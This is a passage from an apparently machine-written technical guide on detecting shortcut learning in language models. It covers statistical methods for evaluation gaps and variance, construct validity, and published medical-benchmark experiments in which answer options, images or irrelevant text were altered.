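Some commercial models do not return scores, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could not correct for bias in Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7. *RBCorr* (2026) suggests estimating the bias by asking for many varied responses, but warns that this may be less precise. A tester should report the uncorrected accuracy in any case, because users receive the biased answers.

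### When the model already knows the answer

BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions with passages that contain the evidence for their answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the passages from 1,519 of its yes-or-no questions. Models tended to answer "yes" when evidence was missing, so the test measured how often a model gave a higher "yes" score to a question whose answer was yes than to one whose answer was no. Guessing gives 50% on this measure.

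Five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance when given no evidence. On MNLI, the same models kept 26% to 51% when given only the hypothesis. Giveaway words in the questions probably don't explain the scores, because a classifier trained on the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% from always giving the most common answer. The researchers also found no sign of memorisation, and concluded that the models most likely used their knowledge of biomedicine.

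When only nouns and verbs were left in the text, the models kept 83% to 96% of their performance on BioASQ, compared with 38% to 47% on MNLI. A tester who saw only the BioASQ result could easily have mistaken the models' knowledge for a shortcut, or for skill at reading damaged text.

Prior knowledge may also affect the comparison with ANLI. Without the premise, six language models kept 15% to 37% on ANLI, about the same as the 17% to 39% they kept on MNLI. GPT-4o kept more on ANLI than on MNLI. Many ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, so a model could sometimes label a hypothesis correctly from prior knowledge, without reading the premise. Leftover cues could also explain these scores.

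A general medical assistant should use prior knowledge, but a system that answers questions about a patient's record should not ignore the record. To test the second system, a tester can edit the record so that the opposite answer becomes correct, then check that the model's answer changes.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis argue that experiments like theirs measure the benchmark as much as the model. When the nouns were removed, the same models lost little on BioASQ, more on MNLI and most on ANLI, because the datasets allow different ways of reaching the right answer. Every model scored at least 93% on the intact cue-free items, so the models could make the inferences without the usual cues. A high score on MNLI therefore does not show whether a model understood the sentences or used cues.

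They recommend publishing a hypothesis-only analysis with any robustness result and, where possible, adding items written after the model was trained. Their results cover only English. They used one prompt wording for each task, so other wordings could change the absolute numbers.

### When the reworded question is harder

A drop in accuracy is weak evidence of a shortcut if the new question is harder to understand. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tried to avoid this by changing only an irrelevant detail in physics problems. They wrote 155 sets of four problems and used an algebra program to prove that the changes could not affect the answer.

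One problem is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 metres per second, and its text also mentions the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, 36 joules, whether the floor measured 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. But the probability it assigned to that answer was about 2.8 times as high with the smallest floor as with the largest. In half of the 140 sets used in the main analysis, at least one change reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 1.65 or more. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this happened in 23% of sets.

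The effects were largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem with an answer of 6.928 newton-metres, mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 made the right answer more than 20,000 times less probable. The physics was no harder, but Mishra and colleagues have not yet checked whether such numbers distract people too.

Nobody can prove in the same way that two sentence patterns are equally easy to read, so a test of templates still needs the comparison with a second domain.

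### Brief training on the test questions

If the weights are available, a tester can train the model on a few of the questions it failed and then test it on others. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, developed this method to find out why models did badly on specially written test sets. They distinguish three outcomes:

- The model now does well on both the old and new tests. Its original training data probably lacked examples of this kind.
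- Its scores barely change. The problem may lie in the model, which cannot easily learn the task from a few examples.
- It does worse on the original test. The new questions conflict with the original ones in some way, perhaps because one of the sets contains artefacts.

One of the sets they examined, written by other researchers, adds the irrelevant words "and false is not true" to hypotheses. This caused errors in models that associated negation with contradiction. Training one model on just 100 examples closed more than 90% of the gap. The same method hardly helped with misspelt words.

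A third set was meant to test reasoning about numbers. One model closed the entire gap after training on 100 examples but became much worse on the original test. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve over 80% of the numerical questions. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were neutral. The model had probably learned such rules instead of arithmetic.

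This method gives information about what a model can learn, which a single round of testing cannot. But an improvement doesn't prove that the model has stopped using shortcuts, since it may have learned a new one from the test. The models in that study were also much smaller than current ones, and a large model that fails after 100 examples might succeed after 1,000.

Putting examples in the prompt is not an adequate substitute. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave the OLMo models five examples with the nouns removed to see whether the models would adapt to such items. These examples helped no more consistently than five ordinary ones.

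### Interventions inside the model

Access to the weights also allows researchers to switch off part of a model while it answers. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", where "frog" is a wrong completion and "mammal" a right one. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the right completion in 95.2% of prompts without a negation but only 50.5% of prompts with one, which is about what guessing between the two completions would give.

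Adding "not" shifted Llama's preference in the right direction in 97.4% of cases, though not always far enough, so the scores alone don't show that it is unable to understand "not". The researchers then blocked attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier words to later ones, in the later layers of the model. Accuracy on negated prompts rose to 67.8%. Five other models improved too, to between 64% and 69%.

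Blocking a component does not teach a model anything new, so Llama must already have been able to process some of the negations it got wrong. This is evidence that those prompts were not too hard for it, and that a competing mechanism favours words associated with "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues tried every layer on the same prompts and reported the best result, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

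Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tested an intervention on a shortcut they had planted. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on film reviews in which certain actors' names always accompanied praise or criticism. Inserting a misleading name lowered the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. After they disabled the few attention components that responded most strongly to the names, a misleading name lowered accuracy by only 6 points, and accuracy on reviews with the original names hardly changed. Because they knew what the shortcut was, they could check that they had found the right components.

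Researchers have also looked for memorisation inside models. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025), Zhu, Tu and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B on questions from a mathematics test, which raised its score from 18.5% to 80.0%. When they replaced the activity of about 5,000 neurons with that of the original model, the score fell to 30.2%. The same procedure barely changed the scores of models trained on other material.

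That last result is only partly reassuring, because most of those models already scored close to the original model, so pulling them back towards it would have made little difference. The score of a model trained on the test's official training questions, which is not cheating, fell from 35.0% to 28.5%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the question format, but the method may also have removed some real skill.

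Interventions need controls of their own. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case in which an intervention changed the answer through a route the model had not been using. Labels for internal features can also be misleading. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning. Inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated 45% to 90% of them.

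Mishra and colleagues used such controls when they switched off four attention components in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 20 sets of physics problems, this more than cancelled the effect of the irrelevant numbers, while random changes of the same size removed only about 2% of the effect on average. Accuracy on 40 other sets of problems barely changed, from 70.0% to 71.3%, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. The same procedure had no reliable effect in the two other models tested, so a tester can't assume that a mechanism found in one model exists in another.

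## How many questions are needed and how much scores vary

A model may score higher with one template than with another just because of which questions the tester happened to write. Before treating a gap in scores as evidence of a shortcut, the tester has to estimate how much the gap would change with other questions, prompts, judges or training runs.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, the US standards institute, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer deciding on a release usually needs generalized accuracy, because users will not ask the exact test questions, but estimates of it are more uncertain.

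### An interval for the gap

The quantity to estimate is usually the difference between two accuracies on the same questions. Suppose a tester asks 200 country questions, each once with a geography template and once with a cuisine template:

| | Right with cuisine template | Wrong with cuisine template |
|---|---|---|
| Right with geography template | 162 | 18 |
| Wrong with geography template | 6 | 14 |

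Accuracy is 90% with the geography template and 84% with the cuisine template, a gap of 6 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating such a gap question by question. Each question here has a difference *d* of 1, 0 or −1, and the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average, is

SE = √(Var(*d*)/*n*).

Var(*d*) is about 0.117, so the standard error is 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from 1.3 to 10.7 points. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true gap.

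If the tester treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would run from −0.6 to 12.6 points and include zero. Pairing narrows the interval because many questions are easy or hard with both templates, and these add nothing to the uncertainty about the gap.

If the tester adds food questions to allow for an awkward template, the test measures the average advantage of the template from a question's own domain. The standard error of this average is ½√(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors for the two domains. If both are 2.4 points, the combined standard error is 1.7. To compare two models, the tester subtracts one model's advantage from the other's on each question and applies Miller's formula to these differences.

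Small gaps need many questions. If the two templates give different results on 12% of questions, as in the example, these numbers provide an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% threshold:

| True gap | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 90 |
| 5 points | about 370 |
| 2 points | about 2,350 |

### Questions that share a template

Those numbers assume that the questions are independent, but a model's answers to questions with the same template tend to be right or wrong together. Miller's correction accounts for the correlations within each such group, called a cluster. For clusters of equal size, it multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* is the correlation between scores on two questions that share a template.

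With 10 templates, 30 questions for each and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 3.9, so the 300 questions are worth about 77 independent ones. If they were spread over 100 templates, they would be worth 250. Writing new templates is therefore much more useful than writing more questions for existing ones.

On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error by only about a tenth.

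Paraphrases of one question also form a cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by bootstrapping whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. Bootstrapping means drawing many new samples at random from the existing results and measuring how much the score varies across them. A tester studying templates can draw whole templates in the same way.

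Neither method is reliable with only a few clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with known true accuracy, and the corrected intervals missed that accuracy too often. Only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the clusters gave the right coverage at every test size. With just one template per domain, no formula can show whether the result would hold for other templates.

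### Testing many correlations

A tester who checks 40 correlations, none of which the model uses, should expect two of them to appear significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/40 = 0.00125. In the example with 200 questions, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the template made no difference) is about 0.02. That would be fairly convincing if it were the only test, but it is well above the corrected threshold if it is the best result of 40.

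*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, offers two less strict methods. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The library applies the chosen method to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

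Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested whether models handle the letters in English words differently from those in random strings. Of 197 comparisons, 25 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Without the correction, chance alone would produce about 10 significant results at the 5% level. The random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that remained significant.

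A stricter significance threshold makes a release test more likely to miss a real shortcut, so the model may still rely on a correlation that doesn't meet the threshold. One compromise is to screen with the Benjamini–Hochberg method and then retest the correlations it flags on new questions.

### The likely size of the published sets

Shaib and colleagues list their results for finished models to two decimal places, without the number of prompts behind each score. The decimals suggest that some sets were very small. Llama 4 Maverick's in-domain scores on the tweets of Sentiment140 are 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50, all multiples of one sixth. The smallest sets that could produce each model's four scores are:

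| Model | In-domain prompts | Cross-domain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 39 | 21 |

These sizes are inferred from rounded numbers. Other sizes, such as 12 or 18, could also produce sixths, but it would be something of a coincidence for all four scores to be multiples of one sixth, and an extraordinary coincidence with 100 prompts.

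GPT-4o-mini's perfect in-domain score on synonyms would then be eight right out of eight. The usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy *p*, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives zero here, as if the result were certain. But a model with a true accuracy of 0.63 would get all eight right 2.5% of the time, so the 95% interval should extend down to about 0.63. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval (an adjusted formula for proportions), which gives a lower bound of 0.68, or a Bayesian interval, which gives 0.66.

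The model's cross-domain score of 0.44 would be four out of nine, with a Wilson interval from 0.19 to 0.73. The gap between the two scores, 0.56, is the largest in the table. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.03 for this gap. But the table contains 32 such gaps, so one or two should reach that level by chance, and the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0016. The test also overstates the evidence, because it treats prompts that share a tweet or a template as independent.

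OLMo-2-7B's synonym gap of 0.37 is harder to attribute to chance, because with 39 and 21 prompts it would be about three standard errors from zero. But sorting prompts by the model's own answers can also produce a gap this large, regardless of the number of prompts.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose a model passes every item. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n*:

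| Items, all passed | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To support the statement "this model fails less than 1% of the time", a tester needs about 300 items without a failure. One failure in 300 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 1.6%, and the tester would then need about 475 items in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

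The bound applies only to the kind of item tested. Passing 300 questions about countries gives no bound on the failure rate for questions about food, longer prompts or templates outside the set. The items must also be independent. If the 300 questions use 10 templates, and questions with the same template nearly always pass or fail together, the test has only 10 independent results. It then supports only the claim that the model fails on fewer than about 26% of such templates.

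### Variation that more questions do not remove

A larger test reduces the error from the choice of questions, but not the error from using a single prompt format or a single judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds these sources together. Without the interactions between them, the formula is

Var(score) = σ²_question/*N* + σ²_prompt/*V* + σ²_judge/*J*,

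where *N*, *V* and *J* are the numbers of questions, prompt formats and judges. Suppose the three standard deviations are 40, 2 and 3 points:

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 300 questions, 1 prompt format, 1 judge | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 questions, 1 prompt format, 1 judge | 3.6 points |
| 300 questions, 5 prompt formats, 3 judges | 3.0 points |

A tester who counted only the variation between questions would report a standard error of 0.4 points for the second design, but the true standard error is nine times as large. Messing found the same problem in votes and judgements from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals based on one judge and one prompt included the target value only 78% of the time instead of 95%. The intervals were centred on a slightly wrong value, so as more data narrowed them, they included the target less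 often than they had with 100 comparisons.

Using the same format and judge for both templates removes some of this variation from the gap, but not the part that affects one template more than the other.

#### Prompt format

The effect of prompt format depends on the task and sometimes on a trivial detail. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, four prompt formats gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth format left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies were cut off before the answer. Messing excluded this format. Including it and scoring the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from under 3% to 70%. A tester who finds one format far below the others should read the replies before concluding that the model is sensitive to wording.

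Choosing the best of ten set-ups after seeing the scores would inflate the result by about 5.5 points through luck alone, given the prompt and judge variation in the example. The tester should choose the formats beforehand and report the average and the range.

#### Sampling

Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Adding questions reduces the effect of this randomness on the score, but repeating each question is often an easier way to reduce it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measures this variation separately from the variation between questions and finds that the randomness in answers is typically the larger source in paired comparisons of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracy near 50% must differ by about 8 points for a paired test to distinguish them. Averaging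 several answers per question reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

Asking each question several times makes a model's score less variable, but only up to a point. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to get steadier scores. At zero, a question that the model would get right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, which hides the uncertainty. Results can also still differ at temperature zero. Messing cites a study in which accuracy at that setting varied between computing set-ups, with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

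Rerunning a test on the same questions cannot show how the score would change with new ones. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, bases its uncertainty intervals on reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing included the variation between tasks and between the programs that connect the models to the computer, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

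#### The judge

Tests that use unanswerable questions often need a model to classify each reply as a guess, a repair or a refusal. Messing had three judges score 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

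Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Keeping the three judges but using five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Adding judges makes the score more stable but not necessarily correct, since all three could misjudge refusals in the same way, so the tester still needs people to label a sample.

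#### The training run

Two copies of a model can have the same ordinary accuracy but rely on shortcuts to very different degrees, as 100 copies of BERT did when tested on HANS in 2019. Using more HANS questions would have made each copy's score more precise, but it would not have reduced the differences between the copies.

Several rules are compatible with both the training data and the held-out score, and small random differences in training determine which one a model learns. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification.

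In a more recent experiment on ordinary accuracy, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model, testing them on 500 programming tasks as training went on. With one version from each run, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, too small to be convincing. Averaging over five successive versions raised it to 3.5. Neighbouring versions of one model therefore vary enough to hide a real difference, but the experiment does not show whether their use of shortcuts varies as much as BERT's did. To find out, researchers would have to train a current model many times and run a shortcut test on every copy.

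A developer about to release one particular model does not need to average over training runs. But the result applies only to that model, so the developer has to repeat the test after any further training.

### Sensitivity to irrelevant text

People testing for shortcuts often replace an instruction with nonsense and attribute any change in the score to the lost meaning or the remaining template. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) show in *Spurious Prompts* that text unrelated to the task can change scores for other reasons. They had a language model write instructions about things like tone, ritual or persona, and filtered out any containing words connected with the task. For mathematics, these words included "number" and "equation". They tested 24 candidates, had the model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the best instruction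 on questions not used in the search.

Qwen3.5-27B, the largest model tested, averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks when given the irrelevant instructions. It averaged 60.1% with the best of seven standard prompting methods and 68.0% with a program that optimises instructions for each task. With the irrelevant instructions, the three smaller models scored within about a point of their results with the best alternative. Other irrelevant instructions made models favour the first answer option or give even numbers, without asking for either.

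These results come from a search for unusually effective prompts, so they show how far irrelevant text can move a score rather than its usual effect. Part of the gain may also reflect weak baselines. With the standard prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% on a set of school mathematics problems, a surprisingly wide range for such a capable model. Some of those prompts may have produced answers that the scoring program could not read.

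A single nonsense instruction may not be neutral, because some quirk of the model might make it raise or lower the score. Testers can account for this by writing at least 20 nonsense instructions with the template and as many without it, then comparing the average scores. If scores vary as much within each group as between the groups, the test provides little evidence that the template matters.

### What to report

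According to Executive Gov, the draft guide in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March 2026, recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors. For a shortcut test, readers also need to know how the tester obtained them. A minimum report contains:

- the number of questions, templates and domains, and the number of questions per template
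- the counts behind every percentage, including replies that the scoring program could not read
- the paired gap with its 95% interval, the method used to calculate it and the clusters it allows for
- every correlation tested, including those that showed nothing, and the correction applied
- the prompt formats, with the score for each, and which of them the tester chose in advance
- the exact model version, the temperature and the number of answers per question
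- the judges, how often they disagreed with each other and how often they agreed with people
- for a clean result, the upper bound on the failure rate and the kind of question it covers

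## What the scores say about reliability in use

A tester can measure the gap between two templates precisely and still not know how often the model will give users a wrong answer. Getting from the score to a claim about reliability takes four steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The test items measure the shortcut rather than something else, such as how hard the questions are.
2. The model also takes the shortcut on the inputs that people send.
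3. Those inputs break the correlation often enough to matter.
4. The resulting errors do harm.

A model might answer "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" because the question fits a grammatical template, but ignore the template whenever the words make sense. The test would then measure a real shortcut that rarely affects users.

### Construct validity

The test has construct validity if its items measure reliance on the shortcut. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s for tests of traits such as depression, which no instrument can measure directly. Reliance on a shortcut cannot be measured directly either, because a tester sees only the model's answers and has to infer how it reached them.

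*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. It divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In a template test, the phenomenon is reliance on a link between sentence pattern and subject matter, the task is to answer reworded questions, and the metric is how often the model gives the original answer.

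About 78% of the benchmarks defined their phenomenon, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, since agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out company tests that were not published at a conference.

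Several kinds of evidence can support construct validity:

| Kind of evidence | What it would mean for a template test |
|---|---|
| Content validity | The items cover the templates, subjects and rewordings that the conclusion mentions |
| Convergent validity | Models that fail this test also fail a differently built test of the same shortcut |
| Discriminant validity | The scores do not simply follow another trait, such as willingness to answer garbled messages |
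| Predictive validity | Models that fail make more mistakes on real questions that break the correlation |

The controlled experiment by Shaib and colleagues has a problem with convergent validity. Its antonym and disfluent versions should both reveal the model's use of the template, but their scores were far apart, so at least one version probably measured something else.

A valid test can still lead to an invalid conclusion if the claim is too broad. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid for measuring school mathematics but less clearly valid for claims about logical reasoning. Similarly, a template test can support the claim that a model answers food questions less accurately when they use a geography template, but not the broader claim that the model is unreliable.

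### From a shortcut to an error rate

Shortcut tests consist largely of exceptions, the questions on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. The score therefore doesn't show how common exceptions are in use. Let *e* be the share of real questions that are exceptions, and *f* the share of exceptions that the model gets wrong because of the shortcut. The share of all answers that the shortcut makes wrong is then *e* × *f*. If *f* is 40%, the results are:

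| Exceptions among real questions | Answers made wrong | Per million questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.004% | 40 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 4,000 |
| 20% | 8% | 80,000 |

The same model, with the same test score, would make twenty times as many of these errors in a product where 20% of questions are exceptions as in one where 1% are.

The value of *f* should include only errors that the shortcut causes. If the model fails 40% of exceptions but would fail 5% of them even without the shortcut, *f* is 35%, and the values in the last two rows drop to 0.35% and 7%.

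A shortcut can also produce right answers. Suppose it raises accuracy on ordinary questions by half a percentage point but lowers accuracy on exceptions by 40 points. When exceptions are 1% of questions, the shortcut makes 0.4% of all answers wrong and corrects about 0.5%, so removing it would make the model slightly less accurate overall. When exceptions are 20% of questions, it makes 8% of answers wrong and corrects only 0.4%. The two effects balance when *e* = *g*/(*f* + *g*), where *e* is the share of questions that are exceptions, *g* is the gain on ordinary questions, and *f* is the loss on exceptions. In this example, *e* is about 1.2%.

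To estimate *e*, a developer can take a random sample of questions from a trial release or an earlier product and have people mark the exceptions. Finding 20 exceptions among 2,000 questions would put *e* between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%. The sample has to come from users like those the model will serve, because visitors to a history website ask different questions from people planning a holiday.

The average also doesn't show who receives the errors or how much harm they do. If the exceptions in a medical product are mostly patients with one rare disease, an overall rate of 0.4% could mean that the model gives 40% of those patients a wrong answer. The same rate would injure nobody in a quiz game, but in a product where one error in a hundred injured someone, it would mean 40 injuries per million answers.

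This assumes people come across exceptions by chance. Someone who wants a model to misbehave can send only exceptions, so their rarity in ordinary use offers no protection. Shaib and colleagues found that the same reliance on sentence patterns could weaken a model's refusals.

### Replacing the right answer with "none"

Medicine is a useful case because wrong answers can do harm and researchers have tested models for shortcuts in several ways. Many of these tests start from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on the US medical licensing exam.

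Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, reasoning step by step:

| Model | Right on originals | Right with "none" | Drop in percentage points |
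|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

These figures come from the article's table. Its running text gives three of the drops in a different order, which doesn't match the scores.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. They take the drops as a sign of pattern matching. The two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, which fits that explanation.

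But the new version may be harder. Suppose a model reliably answers 70 of 100 questions in both versions. On the other 30, it picks the option that fits best. In the original version, this is right 20 times, so the model scores 90. When "none" replaces the correct option, the model picks the best of the remaining options and gets all 30 wrong. Its score falls by 20 points although it has taken no shortcut. A doctor who was unsure of the same questions could lose marks in the same way, but the study did not test any doctors.

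Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, provide a way to check this explanation. They gave 11 models questions from three medical datasets in seven versions, including one with no options at all, where the model had to write its own answer. The average scores for four of the models were:

| Model | Usual options | No options | Right option replaced with "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 85.8% | 64.1% |
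| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 84.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 65.4% | 72.0% | 29.4% |

GPT-5-mini wrote the right answer unaided to 85.8% of the questions, but when the right answer was missing from the list of options, it correctly chose "none" on only 64.1%. On at least 21.7% of the questions, therefore, it could supply the right answer but failed to choose "none", so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain those errors.

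A tendency to avoid "none" could explain many of them. Cocchieri and colleagues also showed the models only the options, without the questions. Random guessing would pick "none" a quarter of the time, but GPT-5-mini picked it on only 3.5% of MedQA items. It may have learned that "none" is seldom the right answer in an exam. Such a shortcut can hardly operate in a clinic, where questions do not come with four answer options.

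Some of the answers scored as errors may be correct. Bedi and colleagues kept only 68 of their 100 altered questions, presumably because another option was still defensible in the rest. Cocchieri and colleagues replaced the right option in every question they used. If another option was still defensible in about a third of their altered questions, a perfect doctor would choose "none" only about 68% of the time, not far above GPT-5-mini's 64%.

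This also affects the paper's main measure of reliability, the share of questions that a model gets right in all seven versions. GPT-5-mini got 58%, but could not have exceeded 64.1%, its score on the doubtful version.

Two further controls would make the substitution test much more informative. One would replace a wrong option with "None of the other answers", so that the original answer stayed correct. The other would have doctors answer both versions. Bean and colleagues similarly recommend separately testing any side skill that a benchmark requires and allowing for it in the score.

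### Missing and swapped images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on questions that combine a short case description with a medical image, from sets named after the journals NEJM and JAMA. When they removed the images, its score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions.

A model may score well without the image by reasoning soundly from the text rather than by using a shortcut. Clinicians who examined the JAMA questions found the text mostly sufficient to answer them. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20%.

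| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-4o scored below chance because it usually declined to answer, which is what a doctor would want from it. The prompts told the models to reply only with an option, which may be why the others guessed, but it doesn't explain why their guesses were so good.

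Further tests help identify the clue. Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with diagnoses from other questions, one at a time. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's score without images fell to 20%, the score expected from guessing. The right answer was still on the list, so a model that had memorised it should have kept choosing it. The original combination of options must have been helping. With the image, the same change raised GPT-5's score to 90.9%, since unrelated diagnoses are easy to rule out.

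Shuffling the options had a smaller effect. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points without the image (10 of 175 questions) and gained 4.6 points with it. Gu and colleagues treat the loss as a sign that the model relied on option order and attribute the gain partly to chance, but chance could account for much of both changes.

In the most direct test of whether the models used the image, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

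Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may be harder to read. The accuracy figures do not separate wrong answers that repeated the old diagnosis from those that named a third one, and only repeating the old diagnosis suggests that the model ignored the new image. GPT-5 got more than half of the altered questions right, which it could not have done by always giving the old answer.

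Nobody can calculate a clinic's error rate from these results without knowing how often images are missing, unreadable or attached to the wrong patient. A failed upload, at least, could easily happen, and a hospital can count such faults in its own records.

### Common distractions and rare exceptions

Some alterations are much closer to what doctors and patients write. In *Understanding the limitations of medical reasoning in large language models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) added medically irrelevant sentences to 512 MedQA cases and asked nine models for a diagnosis without giving answer options. Ordinary exam cases contain almost nothing irrelevant, but they cite earlier research which found that less than 20% of the words in medical conversations were medically significant.

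Ten such sentences lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 38.9% to 29.5%, the largest drop in the study. Larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 lost much less. The researchers also ran variations on Llama 3.1 8B to find the cause:

| Added to the case | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.9% |
| Blank space as long as the ten sentences | 39.0% |
| One irrelevant sentence | 35.4% |
| Five irrelevant sentences | 29.2% |
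| Ten sentences in a single block | 32.9% |
| Ten sentences scattered through the case | 29.5% |

The blank space had no effect, so the model was reacting to the content of the sentences, not the length of the prompt. A clinician checked the sentences for 51 cases and judged that none should affect the diagnosis. This check is useful but limited, since it involved one person and a tenth of the cases.

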